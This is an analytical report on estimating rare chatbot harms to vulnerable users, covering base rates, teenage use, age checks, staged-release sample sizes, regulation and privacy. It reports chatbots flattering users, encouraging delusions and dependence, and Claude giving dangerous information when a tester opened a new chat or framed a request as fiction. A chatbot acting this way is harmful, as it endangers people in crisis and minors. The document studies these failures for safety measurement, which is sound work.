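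The number of lawsuits is very weak evidence of how many deaths chatbots cause. A 1% effect would produce 1,070 extra deaths a year, and there could be as few as 33 lawsuits even then, because families can sue only if they find the conversations, suspect a connection and reach a lawyer. But 106,800 deaths would be expected even if chatbots had no effect, so the same number of lawsuits could also arise if chatbots had caused none of the deaths.

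### People with no known history

Some of the reported cases involve people who seemed well. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his family says that he had no history of mental health problems, and that a police investigation also found none, and no history of family conflict. They say he had used ChatGPT only occasionally for almost three years. Their lawsuit alleges that after he asked about Stoicism in January, the chatbot led him over three months towards nihilism and presented suicide in a harmful way. OpenAI may dispute these claims.

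There are similar accounts of delusions. Etienne Brisson founded the Human Line Project after his uncle, whom he describes as otherwise stable, became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and began cutting off relatives. Psychiatrists in the United States have described a 26-year-old woman who became agitated, with racing thoughts and rapid speech, after long conversations with a chatbot. She had no history of psychotic illness, though that doesn't rule out other mental health problems.

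A person with no known history of mental illness can still be at risk. First episodes of psychosis and mania often occur in the teens or twenties, and many people hide suicidal thoughts from their families. According to WHO, suicide was the third leading cause of death among people aged 15 to 29 in 2021.

A history of mental illness could raise a person's risk even if many cases occur in people without one. Suppose that four-fifths of users have no such history and that half of all cases occur among them. Their risk would then be a quarter of the risk for people with a history (0.5 ÷ 0.8, compared with 0.5 ÷ 0.2). They would account for half of the cases because they outnumber people with a history four to one.

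Geoffrey Rose, a British epidemiologist, pointed out that a large number of people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. Many heart attacks, for example, happen to people whose blood pressure or cholesterol is only slightly raised, because far more people have slightly raised levels than very high ones.

The same could be true of chatbots. If the two groups don't overlap, OpenAI's estimates put 0.22% of users, or 2.6 million people a week, in the groups with suicidal planning or signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose that a chatbot does lasting harm each week to one in 100,000 of these people and one in 10 million of everyone else:

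| Group | Users | Weekly risk of lasting harm | People harmed each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of suicidal planning, psychosis or mania | 2.6 million | 1 in 100,000 | about 26 |
| Everyone else | about 1.2 billion | 1 in 10 million | about 120 |

Both risk figures are hypothetical. With these group sizes, the high-risk group suffers most of the harm only if its members face more than about 450 times the risk of other users. That is possible, since a bad reply is far more dangerous to someone already planning suicide than to someone asking for a recipe. But nobody has measured the ratio, so it is not yet safe to say that the people chatbots harm are rare, even though people with visible signs of a crisis are.

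If a chatbot starts crises in people who were not already in one, testers can't detect this with a persona who is psychotic from the first message. They would need personas who start out mentally well and change in response to the chatbot's replies. They would also need to know how weeks of talking to a chatbot change ordinary people, which researchers still disagree about.

### Weighing the benefits

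Many users in distress believe that chatbots help them. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of Americans aged 12 to 21 in which 92% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice found it helpful. RAND cautions that this may partly reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter. Claude's users also gave high ratings to potentially distorting conversations, which is another reason for caution.

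Trials are better evidence because they measure symptoms instead of satisfaction. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that the first systematic reviews and meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, show potential for language models as clinical tools. But a chatbot that researchers test as a treatment may differ greatly from one that people use alone. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of earlier reviews, covers programs designed to improve symptoms, including some that follow fixed rules and can't improvise a reply. These rule-based programs can't be drawn into a user's delusion as ChatGPT can, so their safety record is weak evidence of ChatGPT's safety.

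The size of the benefit also depends on what people would do otherwise. Mills Rodrigo cites a United States government study in which 40% of adolescents who had a major depressive episode in 2023 received no treatment. For untreated adolescents, the alternative to a chatbot may be a friend, a helpline or nobody. Mediocre support from a chatbot could help someone who has nobody to talk to but harm someone who would otherwise have called a doctor.

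Constant availability may help some users and harm others. Young adults in the JAMA Network Open survey most often gave it as their reason for using chatbots for support, followed by feeling less judged, according to PhillyVoice's *Young adults who use AI for mental health* (2026). The plaintiffs in California list it among the features that they say foster dependence and can displace human relationships. Removing it would protect some users but deprive others of support, whereas users would lose very little if a chatbot stopped encouraging delusions.

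An average benefit could also hide serious harm. Suppose that 10,000 vulnerable users would die by suicide in a year without any chatbot. A chatbot lowers the risk by 2% in the group where 9,500 of these deaths would occur and raises it by 30% in the group where the other 500 would occur. It prevents 190 deaths and causes 150, so 40 fewer people die. The company could truthfully claim that its product saves lives, and a large enough trial comparing it with no chatbot would support the claim. But the company would not learn from the average that keeping the good replies and correcting the bad ones would prevent another 150 deaths.

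## Are minors a rare group or an untested common one?

Minors are a common group of users, but companies' published tests rarely cover them separately. If one user in ten is a minor, a random sample of 29 users has a 95% chance of including at least one. Tests therefore lack minors mainly because companies bar them from products, testers are adults, and researchers need a parent's permission, rather than because samples are too small. Sample size does become a problem for minors who are also in crisis, because they are rarer.

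### How many teenagers use chatbots

The US-based Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 people aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports that 64% used chatbots and about three in ten used them every day. ChatGPT was the most popular, used by 59%, followed by Gemini at 23% and Meta AI at 20%. Half of those aged 13 and 14 used ChatGPT.

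Most of this use is unremarkable. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the same survey, found that 57% of teenagers had used chatbots to look for information and 54% for schoolwork. Fewer had used them for casual conversation (16%) or for emotional support or advice (12%). That 12% is a share of all teenagers, which makes it nearly one in five of those who use chatbots. In a country with about 21 million people of this age, it is roughly 2.5 million.

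These figures count anyone who has ever used a chatbot in a given way, so they can't be multiplied by OpenAI's weekly rates. They also cover only the United States.

### Separating minors from young adults

In two surveys, RAND researchers asked people aged 12 to 21 whether they had ever sought advice or help from a chatbot when they felt sad, angry or nervous. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick et al., 2025) reports that 13.1% had done so as of February and March 2025. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor et al., 2026) reports 19.2% as of that November. Mills Rodrigo's article gives the age range of the first survey as 13 to 21.

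The later paper's conclusion refers to "almost 1 in 5 adolescents", but two-fifths of the people it represents are adults. The papers give separate rates for ages 18 to 21, so the rate for minors follows by subtraction. In November, young adults made up 40.4% of the weighted sample and minors the other 59.6%:

rate for minors = (19.2% − 0.404 × 24.1%) ÷ 0.596 ≈ 16%

| | February–March 2025 | November 2025 |
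|---|---|---|
| Ages 12 to 21 | 13.1% | 19.2% |
| Ages 18 to 21 | 22.2% | 24.1% |
| Ages 12 to 17 (calculated) | about 8% | about 16% |
| Number of minors (calculated) | about 2 million | about 4 million |

On these figures, the rate among minors doubled in eight or nine months while the rate among young adults barely changed. The figures probably exaggerate the doubling somewhat. The second survey also asked about feeling stressed and named Character.AI and Meta AI as examples, which may have prompted more people to answer yes. The minors in the second survey were also older on average, which accounts for roughly one percentage point of the rise. The first survey included only 147 people aged 18 to 21, so the comparison could have missed a real increase among young adults.

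Regular use did not grow. In the first survey, 65.5% of those who had asked a chatbot for such advice did so at least monthly, compared with 42.8% in the second. As a share of everyone surveyed, monthly users fell from 8.6% to 8.2%. Most of the new users asked only occasionally, so the increase is weak evidence of how many young people have the long, repeated conversations in which delusions or dependence might develop.

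### Why tests include so few minors

Anthropic requires users of Claude's website to be at least 18. Its study of 1.5 million conversations should therefore contain no minors, and the company has less reason than OpenAI to publish separate results for them. But 3% of the teenagers in Pew's survey said they used Claude, which would be about 600,000 teenagers across the United States. A company that relies on its age limit when it chooses test personas will leave minors out.

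Consent is a smaller obstacle for surveys than for experiments. RAND got permission from an adult in the household and then the minor's own agreement, and Pew recruited teenagers through their parents. Both got large national samples this way. Families would have to agree to far more for a four-week chatbot trial like the one by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, which admitted only adults.

Recruiting through parents may also miss the teenagers who matter most. In November, 63% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody, and only 16% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. In Pew's survey, 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots, while about half of parents believed their teenager did. A teenager who hides their chatbot use might refuse to join a study that a parent has to approve, or might join and not mention that use.

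Simulated minors avoid the problem of consent, and some researchers already use them. Two of the six personas in the study of companion apps and suicidal crisis were teenagers. Calling minors "untested" is therefore too strong in general, though it is close to accurate for the safety scores companies publish.

### Adults posing as teenagers

The child safety nonprofit Common Sense Media runs tests in which adults pose as minors. For its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) of Claude, published in March, testers gave false ages to open accounts and then behaved like users aged 13 to 17. From January to 25 February, they tested the website and the app, with free and paid accounts, and with Claude's memory and web search on and off. They covered suicide, self-harm, body image, relationships and other subjects, and used no tricks beyond what a typical teenager might try.

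Claude did well within a single conversation. When a tester described symptoms of serious psychosis and refused to get help, it did not back down, and the app offered ways to contact a crisis line. It often asked testers their age, and it assumed they were teenagers if they dodged the question.

Much of this protection disappeared when testers opened a new chat. Even with memory on, testers who had shown signs of suicidal thoughts could then get dangerous information that Claude had just refused to give them. A multi-turn test that scores each conversation separately would miss this failure, because each conversation looks acceptable on its own. Presenting a request as fiction also got around some refusals. In other cases, Claude warned about a risk and then gave the instructions anyway.

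Common Sense Media rated Claude a moderate risk but advised teenagers not to use it for mental health or emotional support. The assessment shows that these failures can happen and were easy to repeat, but it doesn't establish how often a real teenager would encounter them because it gives no failure rates.

ChatGPT accepts teenagers, which allowed a different test. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, published its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* in October 2026. Its testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched its teen mode in August. They rated the product an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18. Some protections worked, such as the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay, but others failed, and some results were worse in the new mode.

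The most serious finding is that parents received no alerts when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes a tester posing as a 13-year-old who talked for 15 minutes about harming herself. Longer sessions on other accounts, some lasting an hour, also triggered no alert. Fowler belongs to the institute, so his account adds detail but isn't independent confirmation.

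Twelve accounts is a small sample, but it is enough to reveal a failure this common. If alerts had worked half the time, the chance of getting none from 12 independent accounts would have been one in 4,096. If they had worked 22% of the time, the chance would still have been only 5%. But the accounts may not have been independent, because all of them were new and a single cause, such as a delay before alerts begin, could explain every failure. The result is therefore strong evidence of a problem with new accounts, but weaker evidence of one with older accounts.

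The two ratings don't show that Claude is safer for teenagers than ChatGPT, because the testers worked at different times and under different conditions. They tested what happens when a minor uses Claude after the company has accepted them as an adult, whereas they tested ChatGPT's parent-linked accounts for the protections given to minors the company knows about. A company with age limits or a teen mode needs both tests, because some minors will get past its age checks.

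In both assessments, adults posed as teenagers and chose what a teenager might type. They knew the dangerous questions, but probably not every slang term or indirect hint that a frightened 14-year-old would use. They also chose prompts to look for failures, so their results don't show how often chatbots fail in ordinary teenage use.

### How companies estimate a user's age

In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out age prediction, a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists four signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics the user discusses. A prediction can change, so an account may move into teen mode after months in the adult version.

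Users whom OpenAI's model classifies as under 18 get less graphic violence, no sexual or romantic roleplay, and less content that promotes risky challenges or extreme dieting. With ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI also stopped the chatbot from implying that it has feelings (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Parents who link their account to their child's can set quiet hours, turn off memory and ask for alerts about acute distress, but they can't read the conversations. Adults misclassified as minors can prove their age to Persona, an outside company, with a selfie or an identity document.

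Anthropic bans users under 18 instead of providing a teen mode. New users must confirm that they are 18 or over. If someone later mentions being younger, a classifier flags the account for review, and Anthropic disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. In late 2025, Anthropic was developing another classifier to detect subtler signs that a user is underage.

Common Sense Media's testers found that Claude kept talking to them after they gave substantial evidence of being teenagers. Anthropic might have closed some of those accounts after a review, but a teenager in crisis could have finished the conversation by then.

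### How many people the age check would misjudge

Suppose that a chatbot has 1 billion users and 10% of them are minors. Its age check recognises 90% of the minors and mistakes 5% of the adults for minors:

- 100 million users are minors. The check recognises 90 million and misses 10 million.
- 900 million users are adults. The check wrongly restricts 45 million.

Teen mode would then contain 135 million people, a third of them adults. Its flags would be correct far more often than those of the suicidal-intent classifier in the earlier example, where only one in eight was correct, because minors are much more common than people in crisis.

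The company can reduce one error by accepting more of the other. The following settings are invented, but they show the choice:

| Setting | Minors recognised | Adults misjudged | Minors missed | Adults restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict only when confident | 80% | 1% | 20 million | 9 million |
| Running example | 90% | 5% | 10 million | 45 million |
| Restrict when in doubt | 95% | 15% | 5 million | 135 million |

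OpenAI says it defaults to the safer experience when it isn't confident about someone's age. This is reasonable if teen mode only slightly inconveniences most adults, who mainly lose access to sensitive content and can get it back. But to get it back, they have to send a selfie or a passport to another company. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that adults had ended up in teen mode and that some worried about their privacy.

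Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published error rates for its age checks in the documents that describe them. The one available figure comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report on OpenAI's plan to let adults generate erotic text. According to Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, the Journal reported that the system had classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* adds that this was the rate "at one point" and that about 100 million teenagers used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI told the Journal that its system met industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has since postponed the feature indefinitely.

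At that rate, the system would miss 12 million minors a week, close to the 10 million in the example. The figure may be out of date. It is also hard to judge without knowing what share of adults the system mistakes for minors at the same setting, since a system that treated everyone as a minor would miss none.

These errors also affect what a ban can achieve. The Youth AI Safety Institute wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it can offer them a safe version. At the example's error rates, a ban would remove 90 million minors and leave 10 million using the adult version. Whether a ban is better than teen mode depends on how well teen mode protects the 90 million and what they would use instead of ChatGPT.

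### Minors who are also in crisis

OpenAI has not published its crisis estimates by age. If 0.15% of minors showed signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, the same rate as all users, that would be about 150,000 of the example's 100 million minors. Their real rate could well be higher. McBain, Cantor and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which 20.4% of high school students had considered attempting suicide. This is a reason not to assume that teenagers in crisis are rare, although the figure is not a weekly rate or a count of chatbot conversations.

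They are still a very small share of users, because 10% of 0.15% is 0.015%. Each further condition shrinks the group.

| Group | Share of all users | Expected in a random sample of 100,000 | Users needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 10% | 10,000 | 29 |
| Minors with signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.015% | 15 | about 20,000 |
| Minors with signs of psychosis or mania | 0.007% | 7 | about 43,000 |
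| Minors with signs of suicidal planning or intent whom the age check misses | 0.0015% | 1.5 | about 200,000 |

Being a minor, being in crisis and escaping the age check may be related, though the table treats them as unrelated. OpenAI's age check uses time of day as one of its signals, so a teenager who can't sleep and talks to the chatbot at three in the morning might look less like a minor than one who asks about homework at five in the afternoon. OpenAI hasn't published whether its age check works less well for minors in crisis.

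Such a link could greatly increase the number of minors the chatbot fails. Suppose that, of these 150,000 minors, it fails 1% of those in teen mode and 5% of those in the adult version each week. If the age check recognises 90% of them as minors, the chatbot fails 2,100, more than a third of them in the adult version. If the age check recognises only 70% of minors in crisis, the total rises to 3,300, even though its overall accuracy has hardly changed.

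National surveys also include too few teenagers who rely on a chatbot every day to show what happens to them. RAND's November survey included 184 people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, 106 of them minors. About 6% of the 184, or around 11 people, did so daily or almost daily, and perhaps six of those were under 18.

Testers can't work out the failure rate for teenagers in crisis from separate tests on adults in crisis and healthy teenagers. A model that fails each of those groups 2% of the time might fail teenagers in crisis 3% of the time or 20%. The right reply can also differ. Telling an adult to call a friend may be good advice, but a 13-year-old may need a parent, or another adult if the parent is part of the problem.

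Testers would therefore need personas that combine age and condition. Testing each of SIM-VAIL's 30 profiles at three ages would raise the number of conversations from 810 to 2,430. Generating that many conversations would be easy, but checking that the simulated teenagers resemble real ones would be much harder. Researchers would normally need a parent's permission to use a real teenager's conversations, and many of these teenagers have not told any adult about them.

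## Can measurement after release supply the missing rates?

After release, a company with a billion users has enough conversations to measure how often its chatbot gives bad responses, even very rare ones. Measuring how often those responses do harm is much harder, since most of the harm happens outside the chat. So far, companies have published only a small part of what they could measure.

An online measurement is an estimate from a sample of real users' conversations with a deployed model, so vulnerable users appear in their real proportions and write in their own words.

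### What OpenAI has reported from real traffic

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 gave 65% to 80% fewer undesired responses than the version released on August 15, depending on the subject. It also reported both versions' scores on automated offline tests, which provide a second estimate of the improvement.

| Subject | Fall in undesired responses, real traffic | Fall in failures, offline tests |
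|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related signs | 65% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 94% |

The last column is calculated from the published pass rates. On suicide and self-harm, for example, the pass rate rose from 77% to 91%, so the failure rate fell from 23% to 9%. Results improved after the update under both methods, which is good evidence that the gains in testing carried over to real users.

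A percentage reduction doesn't supply the missing rate, however, because OpenAI did not publish the starting rate. If the August version failed 20% of the 840,000 people a week with signs of psychosis or mania, a 65% reduction would lower the weekly number failed from 168,000 to 58,800. If it failed only 2%, the number would drop from 16,800 to 5,880.

The cause of the improvement is also uncertain. OpenAI attributes the fall in bad responses about self-harm to both the new model and additional safeguards. The difference between August and October could also reflect a change in who was using ChatGPT, such as students returning to school. An A/B test avoids that problem because both groups use the product at the same time.

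The most useful published rates come from Williams and colleagues, who measured GPT-5.4's replies after its release. They found, for example, 5.2 bad mental health replies per 100,000, or 52,000 per billion. The same measurement also showed them a rise in bad replies involving emotional reliance that their forecast had missed, but by then people were already using GPT-5.4.

Such low rates are sensitive to the automated grader's mistakes. If the grader wrongly flagged two harmless replies in every 100,000, those mistakes would account for almost 40% of the mental health rate.

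### When offline tests and user trials disagree

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives early results from A/B tests alongside offline scores. OpenAI warns that the A/B results have wide error bars because bad responses were extremely rare and the tests were relatively small. It did not publish the error bars or the number of users.

| Model and subject | Offline failure rate, previous model | Offline failure rate, new model | A/B test result for the new model |
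|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant, mental health | 5.6% | 11.7% | Slightly better, low confidence |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, emotional reliance | 1.4% | 5.5% | Worse, low confidence |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, mental health | 53.4% | 31.6% | Slightly better, low confidence |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, emotional reliance | 18.8% | 21.5% | Better, high confidence |

GPT-5.1 Instant failed about twice as often as its predecessor in the offline mental health test but seemed slightly safer with real users. Chance could explain the second result, so this is weak evidence that the offline and online results really disagree. The result for GPT-5.1 Thinking on emotional reliance is stronger evidence, because OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the online improvement. But the offline change was small and could also be due to chance.

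Both kinds of result could also be correct. OpenAI's offline conversations are close to a worst case because they are typically very long and their earlier turns contain bad replies from older models. A new model might be worse at recovering from such a conversation but less likely to get into one.

Suppose 1,000 of every 100,000 conversations with vulnerable users have already gone badly wrong. The old model fails in 6% of those and 0.5% of the others, for a total of 555 failures. The new model fails in 12% and 0.4%, for a total of 516. An offline test of the worst conversations would show failures doubling, while an online measurement would show them falling by 7%. The company would need both results, because the average user is slightly safer and the people in the worst conversations are in more danger.

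Offline and online results continued to disagree in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (March 2026) reports that the model did worse on self-harm than GPT-5.2 Instant in both standard and simulated-user tests. OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses during its online experiments and said it would "investigate the disparities between our offline evaluations and online testing". It repeated this promise in May for GPT-5.5 Instant, whose failure rate in the emotional reliance test had risen from 0.5% to 3.7%.

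OpenAI says that sevenfold increase was not statistically significant. With about 200 independent messages per model, a standard test would find a difference that large significant. The benchmark therefore probably contained less independent evidence than that, perhaps because many of its messages came from the same conversations. Both the offline and the online results may have been too imprecise to settle the matter here.

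Even two offline tests can give conflicting results. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026) compares a new voice model with its predecessor on recordings from users who had agreed to share them and on synthetic prompts. On emotional reliance, the new model scored lower than its predecessor on the recordings (82% versus 88%), though not significantly, and higher on the synthetic prompts (91% versus 72%). OpenAI explains that real conversations are often more ambiguous and include longer histories and more persistent users. It warns that good results on synthetic prompts may not carry over to real use.

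OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. It also tested the model's replies to users under 18 in six areas, including eating disorders and self-harm, and found improvements in all of them. But OpenAI cautions that neither set of results shows how often failures occur in typical use, and it gives no rates from live traffic alongside them. It says it continues to monitor these subjects after launch, so it may well have such rates.

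### How large a staged release needs to be

In a staged release, a company gives a new model to a small share of users and measures the results before extending it to more. Even a small share can be millions of people.

Suppose the old model fails seven users in a million each week, and the company wants to detect a doubling to fourteen. It assigns users at random to the old or the new model for a week. The usual approximation for the number of users needed in each group is:

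n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real doubling at 80%. The result is:

n = 7.85 × 0.000021 ÷ 0.000007² ≈ 3.4 million

The two groups together would contain 6.7 million people, which is more than any laboratory study could recruit but only 0.56% of ChatGPT's weekly users. The company would expect about 24 failures with the old model and 47 with the new one.

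| Change in the failure rate | Users needed in each group | Both groups, as a share of 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Rises fivefold | about 420,000 | 0.07% |
| Doubles | 3.4 million | 0.56% |
| Rises by half | 11 million | 1.9% |
| Rises by a fifth | 62 million | 10% |
| Falls by half | 6.7 million | 1.1% |

To confirm that a repair has halved the failure rate, a company needs twice as many users as it needs to discover that a mistake has doubled the rate, because the repaired model produces fewer failures to count.

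OpenAI's reports of "no increase" are hard to interpret without knowing how many people took part, because the increases a trial can rule out depend on its size. At the example's failure rate, a trial with 420,000 users per group would probably detect a fivefold rise but would usually miss a doubling.

The calculation assumes a perfect grader. If the grader wrongly flagged 0.1% of users in both groups, the false flags would outnumber the real failures so heavily that each group would need about 324 million people. If human reviewers checked the flagged conversations, 3.4 million people per group would still be enough, but the reviewers would have to read about 6,800 false alarms.

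A staged release counts failures that real people experience, which is the obvious objection to it. In the trial that detects a doubling, about 71 people would receive a failed response, 24 more than if everyone had kept the old model. But if the company released the same model to everyone at once, an extra 8,400 people would receive a failed response every week. Staging is much safer than an ordinary release, although that doesn't settle whether the people in the first group should know they are in it.

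A company can reduce the number further by starting with 420,000 users per group, stopping if failures have risen fivefold, and otherwise expanding the trial. It would have to adjust its threshold for each extra look at the data, since repeated checks produce more false alarms. It would also have to run some groups for longer than a week to detect failures that develop over many conversations.

Excluding vulnerable users from the first stage would protect them from an untested model, but the trial would then produce no data about them. They would first encounter the model in the general release, when a failure would affect far more of them.

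### How regulators find rare harms from drugs

Drug regulators have long accepted that trials before approval will miss rare harms. ICH E1, an international guideline from 1994, covers drugs for long-term treatment of conditions that aren't life-threatening. Regulators following it expect about 1,500 people to have taken such a drug before approval, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. By the rule of three, if none of the 1,500 suffers a particular harm, the harm's true rate could still be as high as one in 500. Regulators don't expect these trials to characterise harms that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000. The chatbot failure in the running example is over 140 times rarer than that.

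Regulators rely on reports after approval to find harms that trials missed, as they did with RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus. In trials before its American approval in August 1998, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed a dangerous blockage of the bowel, compared with one of about 4,600 who received a placebo. The difference was not statistically significant. By July 1999, the national reporting system had received 15 reports of the condition in vaccinated infants, and health officials recommended suspending the vaccine. The manufacturer withdrew it that October. Researchers later estimated that it had caused about one case in every 10,000 vaccinated infants. The main trials of the next two rotavirus vaccines each enrolled more than 60,000 infants to look for this harm.

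Reporting worked partly because the condition was easy to recognise. It is uncommon, sends infants to hospital, and tended to occur within two weeks of a dose, so doctors could check the vaccination record and see the connection. Suicide and psychosis are harder to link to chatbot use because they have many causes, may follow months of use, and may be treated by a doctor who never learns that the patient used a chatbot. When a user dies or enters hospital, the company may see only that the person has stopped writing, as it would if they had lost interest.

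Chatbots also change often, whereas a pill keeps the same chemical formula. OpenAI released new versions of its main chat model in August, October and November 2025. A study that followed users of the August version for a year would have ended long after most of them had moved to another model. Its results might still apply to later models, but researchers would have to show that separately.

In other ways, chatbot companies are better placed than drug companies. They usually have a record of each reply, so they can count bad responses without waiting for a doctor to report one. They can also randomly assign millions of people to one of two versions, compare the results, and withdraw a bad version within days. But they lack a regulator that requires them to make these measurements in a standard form and checks the results.

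### What outside researchers can see

OpenAI acknowledges that often only a model's developer can see the most informative evidence about how it behaves, because user conversations are private. Outsiders can use public collections such as WildChat, but those gave less accurate forecasts than recent private data.

In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, design studies of how people use Claude (Anthropic, 2026). Each group used Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers wrote questions for Claude to answer about each conversation, but received only counts and descriptions of groups of similar answers.

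None of the three studies was about users in crisis. The Oxford group came closest, with a study of how people feel while using Claude. Its early results show only an association, but they suggest that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. This is relevant to delusions because users may like a model less when it challenges a false belief.

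Researchers could use this tool to study vulnerable users, but only to a limited extent. At the rate Sharma and colleagues found, 250,000 conversations would contain about 190 with severe potential to distort a user's view of reality. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says that the tool drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. If the minimum were 50 conversations and the tool sorted the 190 by subject into ten equal groups, it would drop all ten. A yes-or-no question would still give the total, so the researchers could learn the rate but little about what had gone wrong. Anthropic plans to raise the minimums substantially, which would hide more of the rare cases.

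Each study also draws a new random sample, so researchers can't follow the same person over time. They could count conversations in which Claude encouraged a delusion, but they couldn't find out what happened to those users a month later.

The results depend heavily on how researchers word their questions. Anthropic removed the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had produced misleading groups. It warns that if a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one every time, however minor. If a researcher asked what kind of distress each user was showing without offering "none" as an option, Claude might report distress in a request for a recipe. Researchers could test their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on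 Claude's data.

The pilot gave the researchers considerable independence. They were free to publish unwelcome findings, and Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that would help people break its rules. Anthropic removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study. However, it chose partners it already knew and trusted, and had the final say over which data to share. It also found the process slow and expensive, and has not yet decided how far to expand it.

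Separately, Anthropic is offering $5 million in grants for independent research on users' wellbeing, along with access to its models and technical support. The grants will pay for open-source evaluations, which could give outsiders better tests. But those tests must be run on real conversations to measure how common a failure is.

### What the law requires companies to report

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, is the most direct reporting law for suicide risk. It covers companion chatbots, which are systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Each report must state how many times the operator referred users to crisis services in the previous year and describe its procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish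 the data. Operators must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts.

The number of referrals is a poor measure of safety, because a chatbot makes a referral only when it recognises a crisis. If 100,000 conversations involve suicidal thoughts, a chatbot that recognises 90% of them would make 90,000 referrals, and one that recognises half would make 50,000. The more dangerous chatbot would appear to have fewer users in trouble. The count also doesn't show how many users there were, how many received several referrals, or how the chatbot behaved afterwards. The reporting requirement doesn't cover psychosis or mania unless the user also expresses suicidal thoughts.

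It is also unclear which products the law covers. Replika and Character.AI clearly resemble its description of a companion chatbot. A general assistant such as ChatGPT can also sustain a relationship with a user, but its maker could argue that it serves a different purpose.

The European Union's AI Act imposes a broader duty. Since August 2025, it has required companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office. These include incidents in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health. A suicide could qualify, but the company first has to learn of the death and accept that its model may have contributed. Like reports of a drug's side effects, these reports can alert the regulator to a new kind of harm, but they can't establish a rate without the total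 number of cases.

The EU's Digital Services Act goes further for platforms and search engines that the Commission designates as very large, a status that requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess risks to users' mental wellbeing and to minors, pay for independent audits, and give approved researchers access to data. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025. But lawmakers wrote the act mainly for services that distribute or find content, so it may not cover a private conversation that involves no search.

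### Privacy objections

All of these measurements require software to examine private conversations, and the more accurate ones also require people to read some. A user who tells a chatbot about a suicidal thought may not have told anyone else, and may not expect an employee to read the conversation to check whether the software labelled it correctly.

Defenders of measurement reply that a chatbot has to process every message anyway and many companies already scan conversations for safety, so counting the results adds little intrusion. But a record that a particular account showed signs of psychosis is sensitive, and a hacker could steal it or a court could order the company to produce it. A company that needs only a count can reduce this risk by deleting each record after counting it.

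Human review is harder to defend without users' permission, but the people with the most to hide may refuse to give it. A company could ask some users for specific permission and check whether the automated grader flags those who agree at the same rate as everyone else. If it did, the reviewers' findings would be more likely to apply to the people who refused.

For outside research, the main worry is that someone could identify a user from the published data. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try this with the results of its pilot. They could not identify anyone, although they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source software project. This is encouraging, but the studies concerned general use, and a study of people in crisis would carry more risk. Anthropic argues that whether a small group poses a privacy problem depends on the subject.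 Narrowing a finding to twenty people who like swimming matters less than narrowing it to twenty who want to end a relationship. By that reasoning, the minimum group size should be largest for conversations about suicide or psychosis, even though these have the fewest cases to count.

Companies could also protect users by adding random noise to published totals, so nobody can tell whether a particular person is included. With a strict privacy setting, the noise might typically change a total by about 14. That would not matter for an estimate of 840,000 users in crisis, but it could hide the difference between 24 failures and 47. A weaker setting, with typical noise of one or two, would leave that difference clear but protect each person less.
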